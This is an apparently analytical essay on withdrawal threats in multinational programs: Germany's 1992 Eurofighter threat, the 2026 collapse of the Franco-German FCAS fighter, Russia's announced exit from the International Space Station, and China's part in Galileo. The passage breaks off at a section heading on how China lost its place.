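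Germany's main difficulty was finding a replacement. The Independent reported that Rühe wanted a new, simpler fighter for less than DM90 million and hoped to interest Sweden and France. He had no design, however. Malcolm Rifkind, Britain's defense secretary, told Parliament that a lighter aircraft would probably arrive up to five years late and waste the billions already spent (Hansard, 1992). Industry sources told The Independent that it could cost up to 20 percent more than the existing design. Rifkind and the industry sources all wanted Germany to stay, but a smaller airframe would still have meant starting again, because every part of the Eurofighter had been designed for the existing one.

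Germany also could not stop the others from continuing. The Independent reported that Britain, Italy and Spain could have continued without a large increase in cost, and British officials were studying whether Britain could build the aircraft alone. Germany's threat was therefore much weaker than France's had been in 1985. But the partners preferred to keep Germany, which had planned to buy 250 aircraft, and Britain, too, wanted a lower price.

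In August the four governments commissioned studies of how to cut costs. Rifkind reported in Hansard (1992) that the first study found production could cost up to 20 percent less and still meet the military requirement in full. It seems unlikely that anyone would have looked so hard for savings without the German threat. The Independent's *Rescue plans for EFA could cut costs by 25%* reported that the price quoted to Germany, including spares and training, fell from DM133 million to DM110 million and then below DM100 million. Germany could save more by leaving out equipment that the RAF wanted, such as some self-defense systems.

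On December 10, 1992, the four ministers agreed to continue with the aircraft under a new name, Eurofighter 2000, and to start production later. Germany stayed because it still needed a fighter, had no better option, and would have had to pay for development anyway. The new name helped Rühe, who had publicly declared the old aircraft dead. Britain had to wait until 2000 for its first deliveries, but the aircraft's main performance targets did not change, according to Hansard (1993).

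FlightGlobal reported that Germany agreed to pay industry DM375 million, about $270 million, to cover the cost of the two-year delay and the reduced German specification it had won. The Bundestag's budget committee twice refused the money before releasing it in 1995. Rühe had also cut the planned German purchase to 140 aircraft, too few to justify the 30 percent of production work German firms wanted. Jeziorski reported that program officials expected him to raise the number to about 180 for that reason, though he worried that parliament would see this as a climbdown.

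In 1997 Rühe repeated that nobody could rule out a German withdrawal, but in October the cabinet approved 180 aircraft for DM23 billion. That sum excluded weapons and maintenance, and the federal audit office expected a total of DM30 to 33 billion, according to Jungle World's *Top Gun* (1997). The official price per aircraft was by then DM125.4 million, and the auditors feared DM177.9 million, according to the same article. These prices may not cover the same items as those of 1992, but even the lower one was well above Rühe's limit of DM90 million. Germany has since ordered 201 Eurofighters in all, including 20 in 2025.

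## The end of the Franco-German FCAS fighter, 2017 to 2026

President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in July 2017, and Spain joined two years later. The program was meant to replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters from about 2040. Its central element was a crewed fighter with a new engine. Drones would fly alongside it, and a secure network called the "combat cloud" would link aircraft, drones and sensors. Müller and Issel, in *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed*, put the cost at €80 billion to €100 billion. Forecast International's *New Year Bringing Big Changes to FCAS Fighter Program* puts it at €100 billion or more, with Germany due to pay a third. In June 2026 France and Germany gave up the fighter before its makers had started to build a prototype.

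### Who was supposed to lead

In 2019 Dassault and Airbus agreed that Dassault would lead the fighter and Airbus the drones and the combat cloud, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. They expected a demonstrator to fly in 2026.

France and Germany had started with an even split of responsibilities under French leadership. Spain's entry upset that balance because Airbus, which already represented German industry, also has factories in Spain. If each country's firms got a third of the work on the fighter, Airbus would do two-thirds of it and Dassault, the lead company, only one-third. Tran (2026) reports in *From Fighter to Cloud* that Dassault thought this unfair. Germany and Spain saw it as work in proportion to payment.

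In a research note that Tran quotes, Jean-Pierre Maulny of the French think tank IRIS blames the original decision, arguing that the two governments chose a 50/50 split in 2017 without asking whether it could work. He thinks they should have given Dassault more of the fighter because it knew more about building one. A joint company might have given the two manufacturers a common interest, but Maulny believes Dassault would have rejected the idea.

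### What the companies and governments disagreed about

The lead contractor on an aircraft normally settles the design and chooses the suppliers, so the companies fought hardest over what leadership meant. Dassault argued that it could develop a combat aircraft "from A to Z" and that the company responsible for the fighter should be in charge of it. It wanted Airbus to work as a subcontractor. Airbus accepted Dassault as lead contractor but said a project of this size needed a more balanced partnership. It asked for "interdependency", with technology, management and work shared to reflect its German and Spanish units.

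The companies also disagreed about sharing knowledge. Dassault brought decades of fighter design to the program as background IP. Müller and Issel cite a report by the German broadcaster ZDF that Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, was reluctant to share sensitive data and patents. If the program failed, Dassault could not take such knowledge back, and Airbus might use it in a competing aircraft. This fear was reasonable, since Airbus now hopes to lead its own fighter project. But a partner without access would have to go back to Dassault whenever it wanted to change the aircraft, which would expose it to hold-up for decades. The companies also disputed who would own the foreground IP and how they would divide future revenue.

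Accounts differ on how much of the work Dassault demanded. Tran writes that it asked for 51 percent of the program's second phase, in which the companies were to build and fly a prototype fighter and two types of drone. In the summer of 2025, press reports said it wanted up to 80 percent of the work on the fighter. Germany's defense ministry warned parliament that giving France such a large share would have significant consequences for German industry. The higher figure may have been a bargaining position, but even the lower one would have given Dassault most of the second phase.

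The governments also disagreed about requirements. France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and Germany needed neither. Friedrich Merz, who was chancellor when the dispute peaked, asked whether the partners should build one aircraft or two to meet the two sets of requirements. Macron's office replied that the three states' needs had included French nuclear deterrence from the outset. The three countries' defense chiefs had also signed a common requirements document by 2019. Germany had accepted the French requirements for years, so they probably don't explain the break by themselves. They seem more likely to have become a reason to leave once German industry no longer expected enough from the project.

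### The threats, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 the companies ended the first serious deadlock by agreeing on workshare and access to each other's existing IP. RUSI's *FCAS*, a commentary from the London defense think tank, notes that the agreement took intervention at the highest political level. The agreement made more design and technology work possible, but the executives soon went back to criticizing each other in public. By the end of 2025 the first flight had slipped to the end of the decade at the earliest.

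In April 2025 Trappier told the French National Assembly that "something is not working" and that the states should find a better way to manage the program. The second phase was supposed to begin that year, but neither Dassault nor Airbus submitted the bid it required. The companies could therefore stop work on the fighter without any government giving notice. Ministers failed to resolve the dispute in the summer and autumn, and the governments missed their own Christmas deadline for a joint statement.

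Each side said it could manage without the other. Dassault had the stronger technical case because it had built the Rafale alone after France left the European fighter program in 1985, and was still producing it. In March 2026 Trappier, whose company would get the contract, said that a new fighter would cost less than €50 billion. A one-third share of FCAS would have cost France about €33 billion and also included the drones and the cloud. France was running a budget deficit of more than 5 percent of GDP, so its ability to pay was less certain than Dassault's ability to build the aircraft.

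Germany was in the opposite position, with a fast-growing defense budget but, as RUSI points out, no fighter and engine developed outside a multinational program since 1945. In November 2025 Germany revealed the Combat Fighter System Nucleus, which RUSI understands to be a way for German firms to keep a national team together if FCAS failed. This was a much weaker fallback than a production line, but the growing budget made German politicians more willing to take the risk.

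Germany also had less reason to compromise than before. Its leaders had previously made concessions on FCAS to keep a Franco-German tank project moving, because they wanted to preserve the country's tank makers. By 2026 those companies were growing faster than they had in decades. Merz also depended on the CSU, the Bavarian sister party of his CDU, and most of Germany's combat aircraft industry is in Bavaria.

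In February 2026 Jürgen Kerner, vice president of the union IG Metall, joined the head of the German aerospace association in urging the government to find new partners. On February 18 Merz said in a podcast that Germany did not currently need the kind of aircraft France did. He said Germany would "not be able to continue the project" unless the two countries settled the matter, and that other European countries were ready to work with Germany. Later that week Guillaume Faury, the chief executive of Airbus, said his company would support building two fighters if its customers asked for them, according to Space Daily (2026). He presented this as a way to save the rest of FCAS from a deadlock over one part.

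The offer gave Germany a way to drop the joint fighter without dropping the whole program. But in March Dassault's Trappier told Le Monde that "Airbus no longer wants to work with Dassault". French and German leaders tried again that month to broker a compromise, and another attempt failed in mid-April. Both governments faced companies that preferred their own alternatives to the terms on offer. Together those alternatives may have been worth more than the joint fighter, though each side may have overestimated its own.

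### Who ended the fighter

Merz and Macron discussed the project at a summit in Montenegro on June 5 and concluded that they could not break the deadlock. On June 8, German officials announced the decision to drop the joint fighter, as Rinke (2026) reported in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. The two leaders made the decision between themselves, although Spain was a full member of the project.

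Some accounts describe a German withdrawal. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Germany had told France it wanted to leave the fighter and continue with the cloud. *Successeur du Rafale* (Lausson, 2026) also describes a withdrawal. The officials quoted by Rinke instead described a joint conclusion, and Merz later said that neither leader had closed his eyes to "this sobering reality". Fakti.bg's *Merz* relays a report by the news agency dpa that Merz suggested abandoning the fighter and Macron agreed, which reconciles the two versions.

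On that account, the fighter project formally ended by agreement, but it ended because Germany wanted to stop. An agreed ending suited both leaders, because Germany was less open to the accusation that it had abandoned France, and Macron did not have to declare all of FCAS dead. Macron's office still made it clear that Germany had given up first, saying that "the German authorities" had considered it impossible to put further pressure on the companies.

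Boris Pistorius, the German defense minister, blamed the companies for the end of the project. On November 9 he told the Franco-German Parliamentary Assembly in Berlin that they had been unable to agree and that the governments were not responsible. He added that the founders had paid too much attention to the "ideological superstructure" and too little to organization and contracts. The missing bids and the failure of repeated political interventions support his view that the companies had an effective veto. Chatham House concludes that governments have few tools for influencing a defense company that prefers to work alone.

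But his second remark weakens his first, because governments had set up the program in 2017 and were also its customers. Germany could have accepted Dassault's terms if it had wanted the aircraft badly enough, but Merz had already said in public that it needed something different. France might have pressed Dassault harder, though an analyst quoted by Tran doubted that the family-controlled company would have accepted Airbus as an equal even then. Trappier told French senators on July 1 that he regretted the abandonment of FCAS, according to Public Sénat's *Avion de combat du futur* (2026). The companies blocked the next contract, but the governments decided to stop looking for a way around them.

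### What stopped and what continued

On July 17 Macron and Merz met near Cologne for a joint session of their cabinets. Macron confirmed that work on the joint aircraft and its engine had stopped, but said cooperation would continue on "all the rest", according to Boursorama's *Berlin et Paris resserrent les rangs après l'échec du Scaf* (2026). Merz said the two countries would go on developing the cloud "in a different format". They agreed to work on a common standard so that their drones and fighters could operate together.

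The engine had little chance of surviving alone, because engineers design an engine for an aircraft of a particular size and purpose. The cloud is easier to separate from the fighter, and two air forces with different fighters need a common network more than two with the same one. The future of the drones is less certain. A standard that lets French and German drones exchange data does not commit anyone to building them together, and RUSI had doubted that joint work on uncrewed systems would continue in detail after a split.

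The partners gave up the fighter before the second phase, when the cost would have started to rise sharply, so they can have spent only a small part of the forecast €100 billion. On June 10 the French armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the Senate that the money already invested would let France "continue to work" on its future aircraft, according to Boursorama's *Quel successeur au Rafale sans le Scaf?* (2026). General Jérôme Bellanger, who heads the French air force, said in October that French teams would continue their work on the fighter, stealth and the cloud nationally, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026).

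It is less clear what either country may do with the other's results. Germany can do little with Dassault's background IP without Dassault's permission. Foreground IP could cause more trouble if Germany joins another program, because its new partners would want to know which FCAS results it was allowed to share, and France would have reason to object to sharing some of them. France faces fewer problems as long as it builds alone, since its firms can start from their own work.

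### France builds alone

France calls its new project the Avion de Combat du Futur (ACF), or future combat aircraft. Bellanger told a parliamentary committee on October 14 that the aircraft should be able to fly conventional missions in 2040. He reached that date by working back from 2050, when it will have to carry a new nuclear cruise missile. France remains open to cooperation with other countries, but he said the aircraft's existence would not depend on such cooperation.

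The project is still small. *Francia toma decisiones tras la ruptura del FCAS* (Libertad Digital, 2026), citing Les Echos, reports that France plans about €2.7 billion in budget authorizations and could spend around €570 million of it in 2027. The €2.7 billion is about a twentieth of Trappier's upper figure for the whole fighter. The article also reports that development of the operational version would start in 2029 and a prototype would first fly in 2031 or 2032.

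Trappier has said that Dassault could build a demonstrator by 2031 if it gets a contract by early 2027, according to a secondhand report, NewsInfo.Ru's *Французское небо готовится к смене караула*. The report also gives 2045 as a possible date for entry into service, five years later than the air force wants. Until then, France will rely on the F5, an upgraded Rafale that will carry the first components of the new aircraft.

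Renaud Bellais, of the Fondation Jean Jaurès, called the outcome a Pyrrhic victory for Dassault and France because he thinks France cannot pay for the development alone. Foreign partners could share the cost, and Libertad Digital mentions India and Sweden. But according to Boursorama's *Super Rafale* (2026), Trappier said in August that Dassault does not develop aircraft jointly with foreign countries, although it can cooperate with them. France will probably struggle to get a large contribution from a country that has no say in the design.

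### Germany looks for another partner

Germany gave up the joint fighter without a replacement ready. It has begun to receive American F-35s, but it bought those to replace its old Tornado bombers, so the Eurofighter still has no successor. In June Airbus and seven German companies, including the engine maker MTU and the electronics firm Hensoldt, formed a group called Team Gen 6 to promote a new fighter. Pistorius said in November that German industry could not manage such a project alone. According to AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026), he said that either Germany could join GCAP, the British-Italian-Japanese program, or Airbus could develop a fighter with other European partners for the early 2040s.

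GCAP is further along and aims to put its aircraft into service by the mid-2030s. Its three main contractors already own equal shares of a joint company that will design and produce the fighter. FCAS lacked this kind of arrangement, but it also leaves less room for a newcomer. Britain, Italy and Japan would all have to agree to change their treaty, and would have to take work from their own firms to give Germany a large share. RUSI expected German industry to demand at least an equal share and warned that reopening the agreements would threaten the program.

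On October 8 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, invited Germany to join GCAP. Merz discussed the idea in Japan later that month. *Merz Weighs German Role in Japan, Italy and Britain's GCAP Project* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Japanese hoped for a German decision by the start of 2027.

Italy's position was less clear. In mid-November the Financial Times reported that the Italian defense minister, Guido Crosetto, had firmly opposed an equal role for Germany. According to Mediafax's *Italia se opune planurilor Germaniei de a participa la dezvoltarea unui avion*, he had suggested making Germany an observer, like Canada, with no part in the design. A German official called this "unacceptable". Italian and Japanese officials feared delay and the loss of contracts for their own companies.

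Italy strongly denied opposing German membership (Kington 2026, *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program*). Its defense ministry said that observer status would let the countries exchange information at once and would be a step toward full membership (UA.News, *Italy offers Germany observer status in GCAP*). On November 30 Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said that enlargement could "bring benefits to all", though she wanted to assess it with the other partners (Manni 2026, *Difesa, l'Italia apre alla Germania nella fabbricazione del nuovo jet*). These statements are compatible with the Financial Times report if Italy wants German money and orders soon but would rather postpone the argument over workshare.

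Germany has the largest defense budget in the European Union and could buy many aircraft, which gives it something to offer GCAP. But its bargaining position is weaker than it would be if FCAS had continued, because GCAP's members know that Germany's other option is a fighter that does not yet exist. Spain has stayed with Germany, and the two are considering work with the Swedish manufacturer Saab. Working with Saab would not solve the engine problem, because neither Germany nor Sweden has a ready source for a new fighter engine. Sash Tusa, an analyst quoted by Tran, thought a German-Swedish venture might be lopsided and unstable because Germany's economy is so much larger.

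Pistorius told the parliamentary assembly on November 9 that Germany would decide in the first quarter of 2027. Two days earlier, he had said his government first had to find out whether joining GCAP would delay the program, since a long delay would be "hardly acceptable" to anyone involved. In Rome on November 30, Merz still described GCAP as "one of the two alternatives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026). He and Meloni asked their defense ministers to begin talks with industry.

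## Russia's announced withdrawal from the International Space Station

Russia and the United States designed the International Space Station (ISS) so that each country's half would depend on the other. NASA manages one half, which includes the European and Japanese laboratories and a Canadian robot arm, and Russia's Roscosmos operates the other. In July 2022 the head of Roscosmos announced that Russia had decided to leave "after 2024". More than four years later, Russia still sends crews and fuel to the station.

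### How the two halves depend on each other

The station orbits about 260 miles up, where a trace of atmosphere slows it down, and without regular pushes back to its proper height it will sink and break up. Russia provides most of that push with its unpiloted Progress cargo ships, according to Spaceflight Now's *Russia says it will pull out of space station project after 2024*. A Progress can raise the station by firing its own engines or by pumping propellant into the station's tanks for its thrusters. The Progress that docked on November 26, 2026, carried 750 kg of fuel for the station, according to TASS's *Progress cargo spacecraft carrying Teledroid robot docks with ISS*.

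The American half supplies most of the station's electricity and its satellite communications. It also has four large gyroscopes, which can turn the station without burning fuel but cannot raise its orbit. In NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1998), Russia agreed to supply a power platform averaging 19 kilowatts, alongside 75 kilowatts from the American solar arrays, but it never launched the platform. Engineers later designed a science and power module, known by its Russian initials NEM, to reduce Russia's dependence on American power, but they have not finished it, according to Scientific American's *Russia Quietly Changed Its Space Station Plans. Here’s What That Means*.

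Each half also needs someone aboard who knows how to run it. If Americans flew only on American ships and Russians only on Russian ones, an emergency that sent one ship home early could leave half the station without an operator. Each agency therefore puts one of its own people on the other's flights. Between the last shuttle flight in 2011 and the first SpaceX Crew Dragon missions in 2020, NASA had no crew vehicle and had to pay Russia for seats, as *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* recounts. Once NASA had a vehicle again, it could trade seats instead.

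### Who owns the modules

The partners' rights come from an intergovernmental agreement of January 1998 (Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998)). Each partner owns the modules it provides and keeps jurisdiction over them. Russia therefore owns five of the six pressurized compartments in its half of the station. The most important are Zvezda, the service module, and Nauka, a laboratory launched in 2021. The others are Poisk, Rassvet and Prichal.

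The sixth compartment, Zarya, belongs to the United States, and the 1998 memorandum lists it among NASA's contributions. NASA paid for it, the Russian company Khrunichev built it, and in November 1998 it became the first piece of the station in orbit. But Roscosmos operates Zarya, which connects the Russian modules to the rest of the station. If Russia detached its own modules and left, it would have no right to take Zarya, and NASA would have to learn to operate it.

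There are limits on what a partner can do with a module it owns. A partner that plans a significant design change must notify any other partners the change may affect, and they can ask for consultations. Russia also can't sell a module to a country outside the program without the other partners' consent.

### The exit clause

Under Article 28 of the agreement, a state can withdraw at any time by giving at least one year's written notice to the United States, the treaty's depositary. The partners must then "endeavour to reach agreement" on the terms of withdrawal before the notice period ends. If Russia withdrew, Roscosmos would leave its memorandum with NASA on the same day. Some duties, including those on liability, would continue.

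The article sets no exit fee and no rule for sharing the costs of a departure. It specifies what happens to the hardware only if Canada leaves. Because the agreement treats Canada's robotic equipment as "an essential part of the Space Station", Canada would have to hand over any hardware, drawings, software and spares that the United States requested. The United States would pay compensation for equipment it took over. No such rule covers Russia, although the station needs Russian engines at least as much as a Canadian arm. Russia may have been in a position to refuse such a rule, because it had a working station of its own, Mir, when it accepted its invitation to join in 1993.

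Russia must give a year's notice before it withdraws. The partners would have that year to settle who would reboost the station, who would operate Zarya and whether Zvezda would stay attached. A year is very little time to replace a propulsion system in orbit. Outsiders can also use this rule as a simple test of a Russian threat. To leave by the end of 2024, Russia had to give notice by the end of 2023.

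### The threats of 2021 and 2022

Dmitry Rogozin, who headed Roscosmos until July 2022, began threatening in 2021 to withdraw Russia from the station. He said Russia could not agree to stay beyond 2024 unless the United States lifted sanctions on two Russian companies that it suspected of military ties, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu (2022). Rogozin repeated the threat many times after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and Western governments imposed further sanctions. President Vladimir Putin never clearly endorsed it, and Roscosmos was meanwhile talking to NASA about staying until 2030.

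On July 15, 2022, Putin replaced Rogozin with Yuri Borisov, a former deputy prime minister. The same day, the two agencies completed a deal to swap seats until June 30, 2025. On July 26, Borisov told Putin that "the decision about withdrawing from the station after 2024 has been made". He added that Russia would fulfill all its obligations but gave no date for leaving.

NASA learned of the decision from the news. Its station director, Robyn Gatens, said there was "nothing official yet", and the White House also said it had received no formal notice. When Reuters asked Roscosmos to clarify, a spokeswoman pointed to Borisov's remarks without saying whether they were the agency's official position. The one-year notice period for withdrawal never began.

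### The extensions, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the Russian government approved crewed operation of its segment of the station until 2028, according to TASS. By then the other partners had committed to operating the station until 2030. The heads of NASA and Roscosmos met in July 2025, the first such meeting since 2018, and agreed to operate the station until 2028 and bring it down in 2030 (Interfax's *Russian space station deployment within ISS segment depends on U.S* (2026)).

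That plan lasted a year. On July 14, 2026, Dmitry Bakanov, who now heads Roscosmos, met NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan and agreed to keep the station going through 2030. The Moscow Times reported that the two countries had also worked out a joint program to end the station's flights late in 2030. They would then be ending the project together, rather than Russia withdrawing from it. In September, Bakanov told the Russian prime minister that the Americans had asked for the two extra years and Russia had agreed, according to the newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

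On October 28 Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, told the upper house of parliament that Russia was discussing a "possible extension" to 2032 with its partners (Interfax's *Россия обсуждает с партнерами продление эксплуатации МКС до 2032 года*). He may have been giving the date of the station's descent, not promising four more years of operation beyond the old 2028 date. On the same day Bakanov told reporters that the Americans had asked to move the end of operations from 2028 to 2030, and that the station would come down in 2031 or 2032, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). But there is also some evidence for extending operations to 2032. Vladimir Solovyov, general designer at Energia, the company that builds Russia's crewed spacecraft, had said in April that the United States had already budgeted for operating the station until then.

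So far the two agencies have confirmed only an extension to 2030. Bakanov said in October that they had extended the seat swaps to that year at NASA's request (ABC Color, *Rusia y sus socios extranjeros barajan extender la explotación de la EEI*, 2026). A NASA spokesman confirmed the extension in November (Lenta.ru, 2026).

### What Borisov's announcement meant

Borisov may simply have been describing the existing schedule. In *Russia says it will leave the International Space Station after 2024*, Tingley (2022) pointed out that the partners were then committed to the station only until 2024, so any of them could have said it would stop taking part "after 2024". Scott Pace, a former head of staff at the US National Space Council, found it "helpful for planning" that Russia had reaffirmed its commitment up to that year. He thought the open question was how the partners would manage the transition,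 including who would maintain the station's altitude and what would happen to the Russian modules.

This reading explains why Russia sent no notice and had just signed a seat-swap deal that ran into 2025. It fits Borisov's wording less well, because a government that is only restating a schedule doesn't need to announce a decision to leave. The historian John Logsdon took the statement "a bit more seriously" than Rogozin's threats because a new agency head had made it in a meeting with Putin.

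Russia may also have been bargaining over sanctions. Rogozin certainly was, since he named the companies and said what he wanted. As far as the reports of his meeting show, Borisov asked for nothing, so the Americans had nothing to concede. If Russia hoped for sanctions relief, it seems to have got little. It extended its participation in 2023 and again in 2026, and in November 2026 Bakanov told foreign diplomats that cooperation on the ISS continued despite sanctions, according to M24 (2026).

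The retired astronaut Scott Kelly called the announcement "bluster" and predicted that Russia would stay as long as it could afford to, because the station gave Putin credibility at home and abroad. Borisov, who was eleven days into the job, also had a domestic reason to talk about leaving. He wanted a new national station, which is easier to justify if the old one is about to end. There is no direct evidence that this was his motive. On balance, Rogozin's statements look like bargaining, and Borisov's looks like an imprecise statement of plans worded for an audience in Moscow.

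### The Russian Orbital Station

Russia had nowhere to send its crews other than the ISS. In July 2022, Borisov claimed only that Russia would be ready to begin building its planned replacement, the Russian Orbital Station, by the end of 2024. Even if everything had gone to plan, Russia would have left the ISS before the new station was ready.

The idea dates from December 2014, when Oleg Ostapenko, then head of Roscosmos, spoke of a station in a high-latitude orbit from which crews could observe most of Russia. By 2021 officials had decided to build it around the unfinished NEM, mainly because the hull was already standing in Energia's factory. According to Scientific American, the module was poorly suited to the job. It had no gyroscopes to control its orientation and only one docking port, so a cargo ship could not attach while a crew was visiting. It also lacked a toilet and a main computer.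 Roscosmos planned to launch it on a version of the Angara rocket that had never flown, from a spaceport that had no pad for it.

In July 2024 Roscosmos approved a schedule for Russia's planned space station and put the cost at about 609 billion rubles, or roughly $7 billion. In December 2025 Manturov announced that the station would use the same orbit as the ISS, inclined at 51.6 degrees to the equator. Under the new plan, Russia will assemble the station on the ISS. It will discard Prichal, attach a new node module to Nauka in its place, add NEM and an airlock, and then separate Nauka and the three new modules from the rest of the ISS.

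| | Schedule of July 2024 | Plan as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit | Polar | Same as the ISS |
| First new module | NEM, 2027 | Node module, 2028 |
| Four modules together | By 2030 | By 2030, including Nauka |
| Separation from the ISS | Not needed | 2030 |
| Full station | 2033 | 2034 |

Kommersant (2026) gives the earlier dates. The later ones come from Energia's documents and from the station's chief designer, Vladimir Kozhevnikov, in Interfax's *Russian Orbital Station's deployment in new orbit scheduled for 2030-2034* (2026). Kozhevnikov also said that Nauka could not become a station by itself.

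The change made the project cheaper and more likely to succeed, because Russia can use a laboratory already in orbit and launch crews from Baikonur on ordinary Soyuz ships. But the change also weakened any future threat to leave. Russia could have left the ISS partnership without harming its plans for a polar station. Now it needs the ISS as an assembly site until the last new module arrives. If it left before then, it would have to either detach Nauka without the equipment to operate independently or leave it behind.

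On April 7, 2026, Solovyov acknowledged that Russia was "heavily dependent on our American colleagues" in deploying the new station, and said they kept asking to fly the ISS for longer. Bakanov maintains that the extension to 2030 will not delay the Russian station because the two projects run in parallel. The extension may even help the Russian project. Energia's documents required all the work to be complete before June 2030, when its planners expected the ISS to begin a rapid descent, but according to Vesti (2026), the company was still building the first new module in October 2026. Nauka also needs repairs, including to a leaking cooling system.

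Pavel Luzin, an analyst at the Saratoga Foundation, expects at least a gap in Russian crewed flight and sees no progress in Russia's long search for partners. Bakanov offers foreign governments one advantage over the ISS, whose rules limit whom Russia can fly. He told the diplomats that Russia could work with any country on its own station.

### Why the threat still worried NASA

Russia's 2022 threat to leave was not very credible by Schelling's test, because Russia had more to lose by leaving than by staying. If it had left, its crews would have had no destination for several years, and it would have lost the international standing that Kelly described while remaining under sanctions. France was far better placed when it left the European fighter program in 1985, because Dassault was already building a demonstrator, while Russia had only an unfinished hull.

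NASA could not rely entirely on that calculation, because it might have lost the station if Russia left. "You can't have an amicable divorce", the former astronaut Garrett Reisman told Reuters. Logsdon thought it possible, though not very probable, that the partners would have to abandon the ISS early. Russia had also just accepted heavy economic losses to invade Ukraine, so it might not have given its space program much priority. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, said the agency had contingency plans and could keep the station running in the short term.

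The Americans responded mainly by reducing their reliance on Russia. In June 2022, a month before Borisov's announcement, NASA used a Northrop Grumman Cygnus cargo ship to raise the station's orbit. Spaceflight Now reported that the agency still could not supply all the fuel and thrust the station needed, and that one option was to pay Russia for reboosts, as it had once paid for astronauts' seats. A SpaceX cargo Dragon first reboosted the station in November 2024. In August 2025 SpaceX launched another Dragon with extra propellant and engines in its trunk for repeated reboosts.

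The partners had expected Russia to steer the station into an empty part of the Pacific at the end of its life, but in June 2024 NASA gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million to build a deorbit vehicle. Fear of a Russian exit was not the only reason, since the job requires far more fuel than a single Progress carries. The contract still weakens Russia's bargaining position, because it gives NASA part of a substitute for Russian propulsion while Russia has no substitute for American electrical power.

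Aging hardware may weaken Russia's position further. A tunnel at the rear of Zvezda has leaked air for years, and in June 2026 five of the seven people aboard took shelter in a Crew Dragon while the other two prepared for repairs. The tunnel leads to a cargo port that is the best place from which to reboost the station, according to Wall (2026) in *Russia launches Progress cargo ship to the International Space Station*. The Progress that arrived in November was next in line for that port but docked at Rassvet, which normally receives crewed ships, according to Kommersant's *Грузовой корабль «Прогресс МС-36» с «Теледроидом» пристыковался к МКС*. Anonymous NASA officials had told Ars Technica that the tunnel might go out of service. Bakanov denied in October that Russia planned to close it.

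Even so, the Americans need Russia, which is why they asked it to stay until 2030. An extension to 2032 would be harder to arrange, because Russia intends to detach Nauka and its new modules in 2030. Russia would have to either keep its new station attached to the ISS for two more years or detach it while its partners' crews were still living on the ISS. The 1998 agreement gives Russia ownership of those modules, but it has no rule on when Russia may remove them.

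## China's partnership in Galileo and its turn to BeiDou

When China joined Galileo, the European Union's planned satellite navigation system, in October 2004, it already had a small system of its own, BeiDou. It therefore had an alternative to the joint program, unlike Russia, which had nowhere else to send its crews when it talked of leaving the ISS. China pledged €200 million to Galileo, but by 2007 the Europeans had shut it out of the bodies that ran the project. In 2020 China completed a global version of BeiDou.

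### How satellite navigation works

Each navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time along with its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would be enough to fix its position if it had a perfect clock. Because its clock is cheap, every measurement is off by the same amount:

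measured distance = true distance + speed of light × receiver's clock error

With four satellites, the receiver has four equations and can solve for its three coordinates and its own clock error. This doesn't remove errors in the satellites' clocks. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so if a satellite's clock is wrong by ten billionths of a second, the measured distance to that satellite is off by three meters.

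The owner of a satellite navigation system can encrypt the best signal, degrade the public one or switch it off. Until May 2000 the United States limited civilian users of its Global Positioning System (GPS) to an accuracy of roughly 100 meters, and it kept the ability to do so again. In *Europe Decides to Build Up its Own Global Satellite Navigation System*, Hein, who helped design Galileo's signals, counts ending dependence on GPS as one of only two sound reasons for building Galileo, the other being technological leadership. He thinks Galileo's supporters exaggerated many of its other benefits.

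Anyone can use Galileo's open signals free of charge. The main one is centered on the same frequency as the civilian GPS signal, which makes it easier to build a receiver that uses both. Galileo also has the Public Regulated Service (PRS), an encrypted, jam-resistant signal for authorized government users. European governments describe Galileo as a civil system that the military may use, but Hein notes that the PRS specification closely resembles that of a military service.

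### What China signed and what it paid

The European Union and China signed a cooperation agreement on Galileo in Beijing on October 30, 2003. Its text, published in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Co-operation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), covers research, manufacturing, training, trade and radio frequencies. Cooperation on the Public Regulated Service (PRS), Galileo's security features or classified information would have required a separate agreement. Europe therefore did not break a written promise when it later refused China access to PRS.

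Either side could end the agreement with three months' notice, and intellectual property rights acquired under it would survive. But the agreement may never have taken effect. Britain marked it "not in force" in 2007, and the Dutch government's treaty register entry, *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)*, shows no ratification by China or the EU. China's practical role came from a separate deal with the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which the EU and ESA had set up to manage development.

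The Joint Undertaking's statement in Times Higher Education's *Concrete involvement of Chinese Industries in the Galileo Programme* (2005) divided the €200 million into €70 million for development and €130 million for deployment. Of the €70 million, China agreed to pay €5 million in cash as an entry fee and to spend the rest on Galileo services and infrastructure in China, SpaceNews reported in February 2008. China probably never paid the €130 million, because it lost its place before deployment began in earnest.

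In July 2005 a state-owned company, China Galileo Industries, signed the first three contracts, for a fisheries system, a study of how the upper atmosphere affects signals, and standards for location services. China also got the job of building a transponder for relaying distress calls and a reflector that lets ground stations measure a satellite's distance with a laser, both for the first Galileo satellites. Flight International reported that the owners of China Galileo Industries included China Aerospace Science and Technology, the main contractor for China's space program. Anything its engineers learned from Galileo could therefore easily have reached BeiDou.

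### How China lost its place

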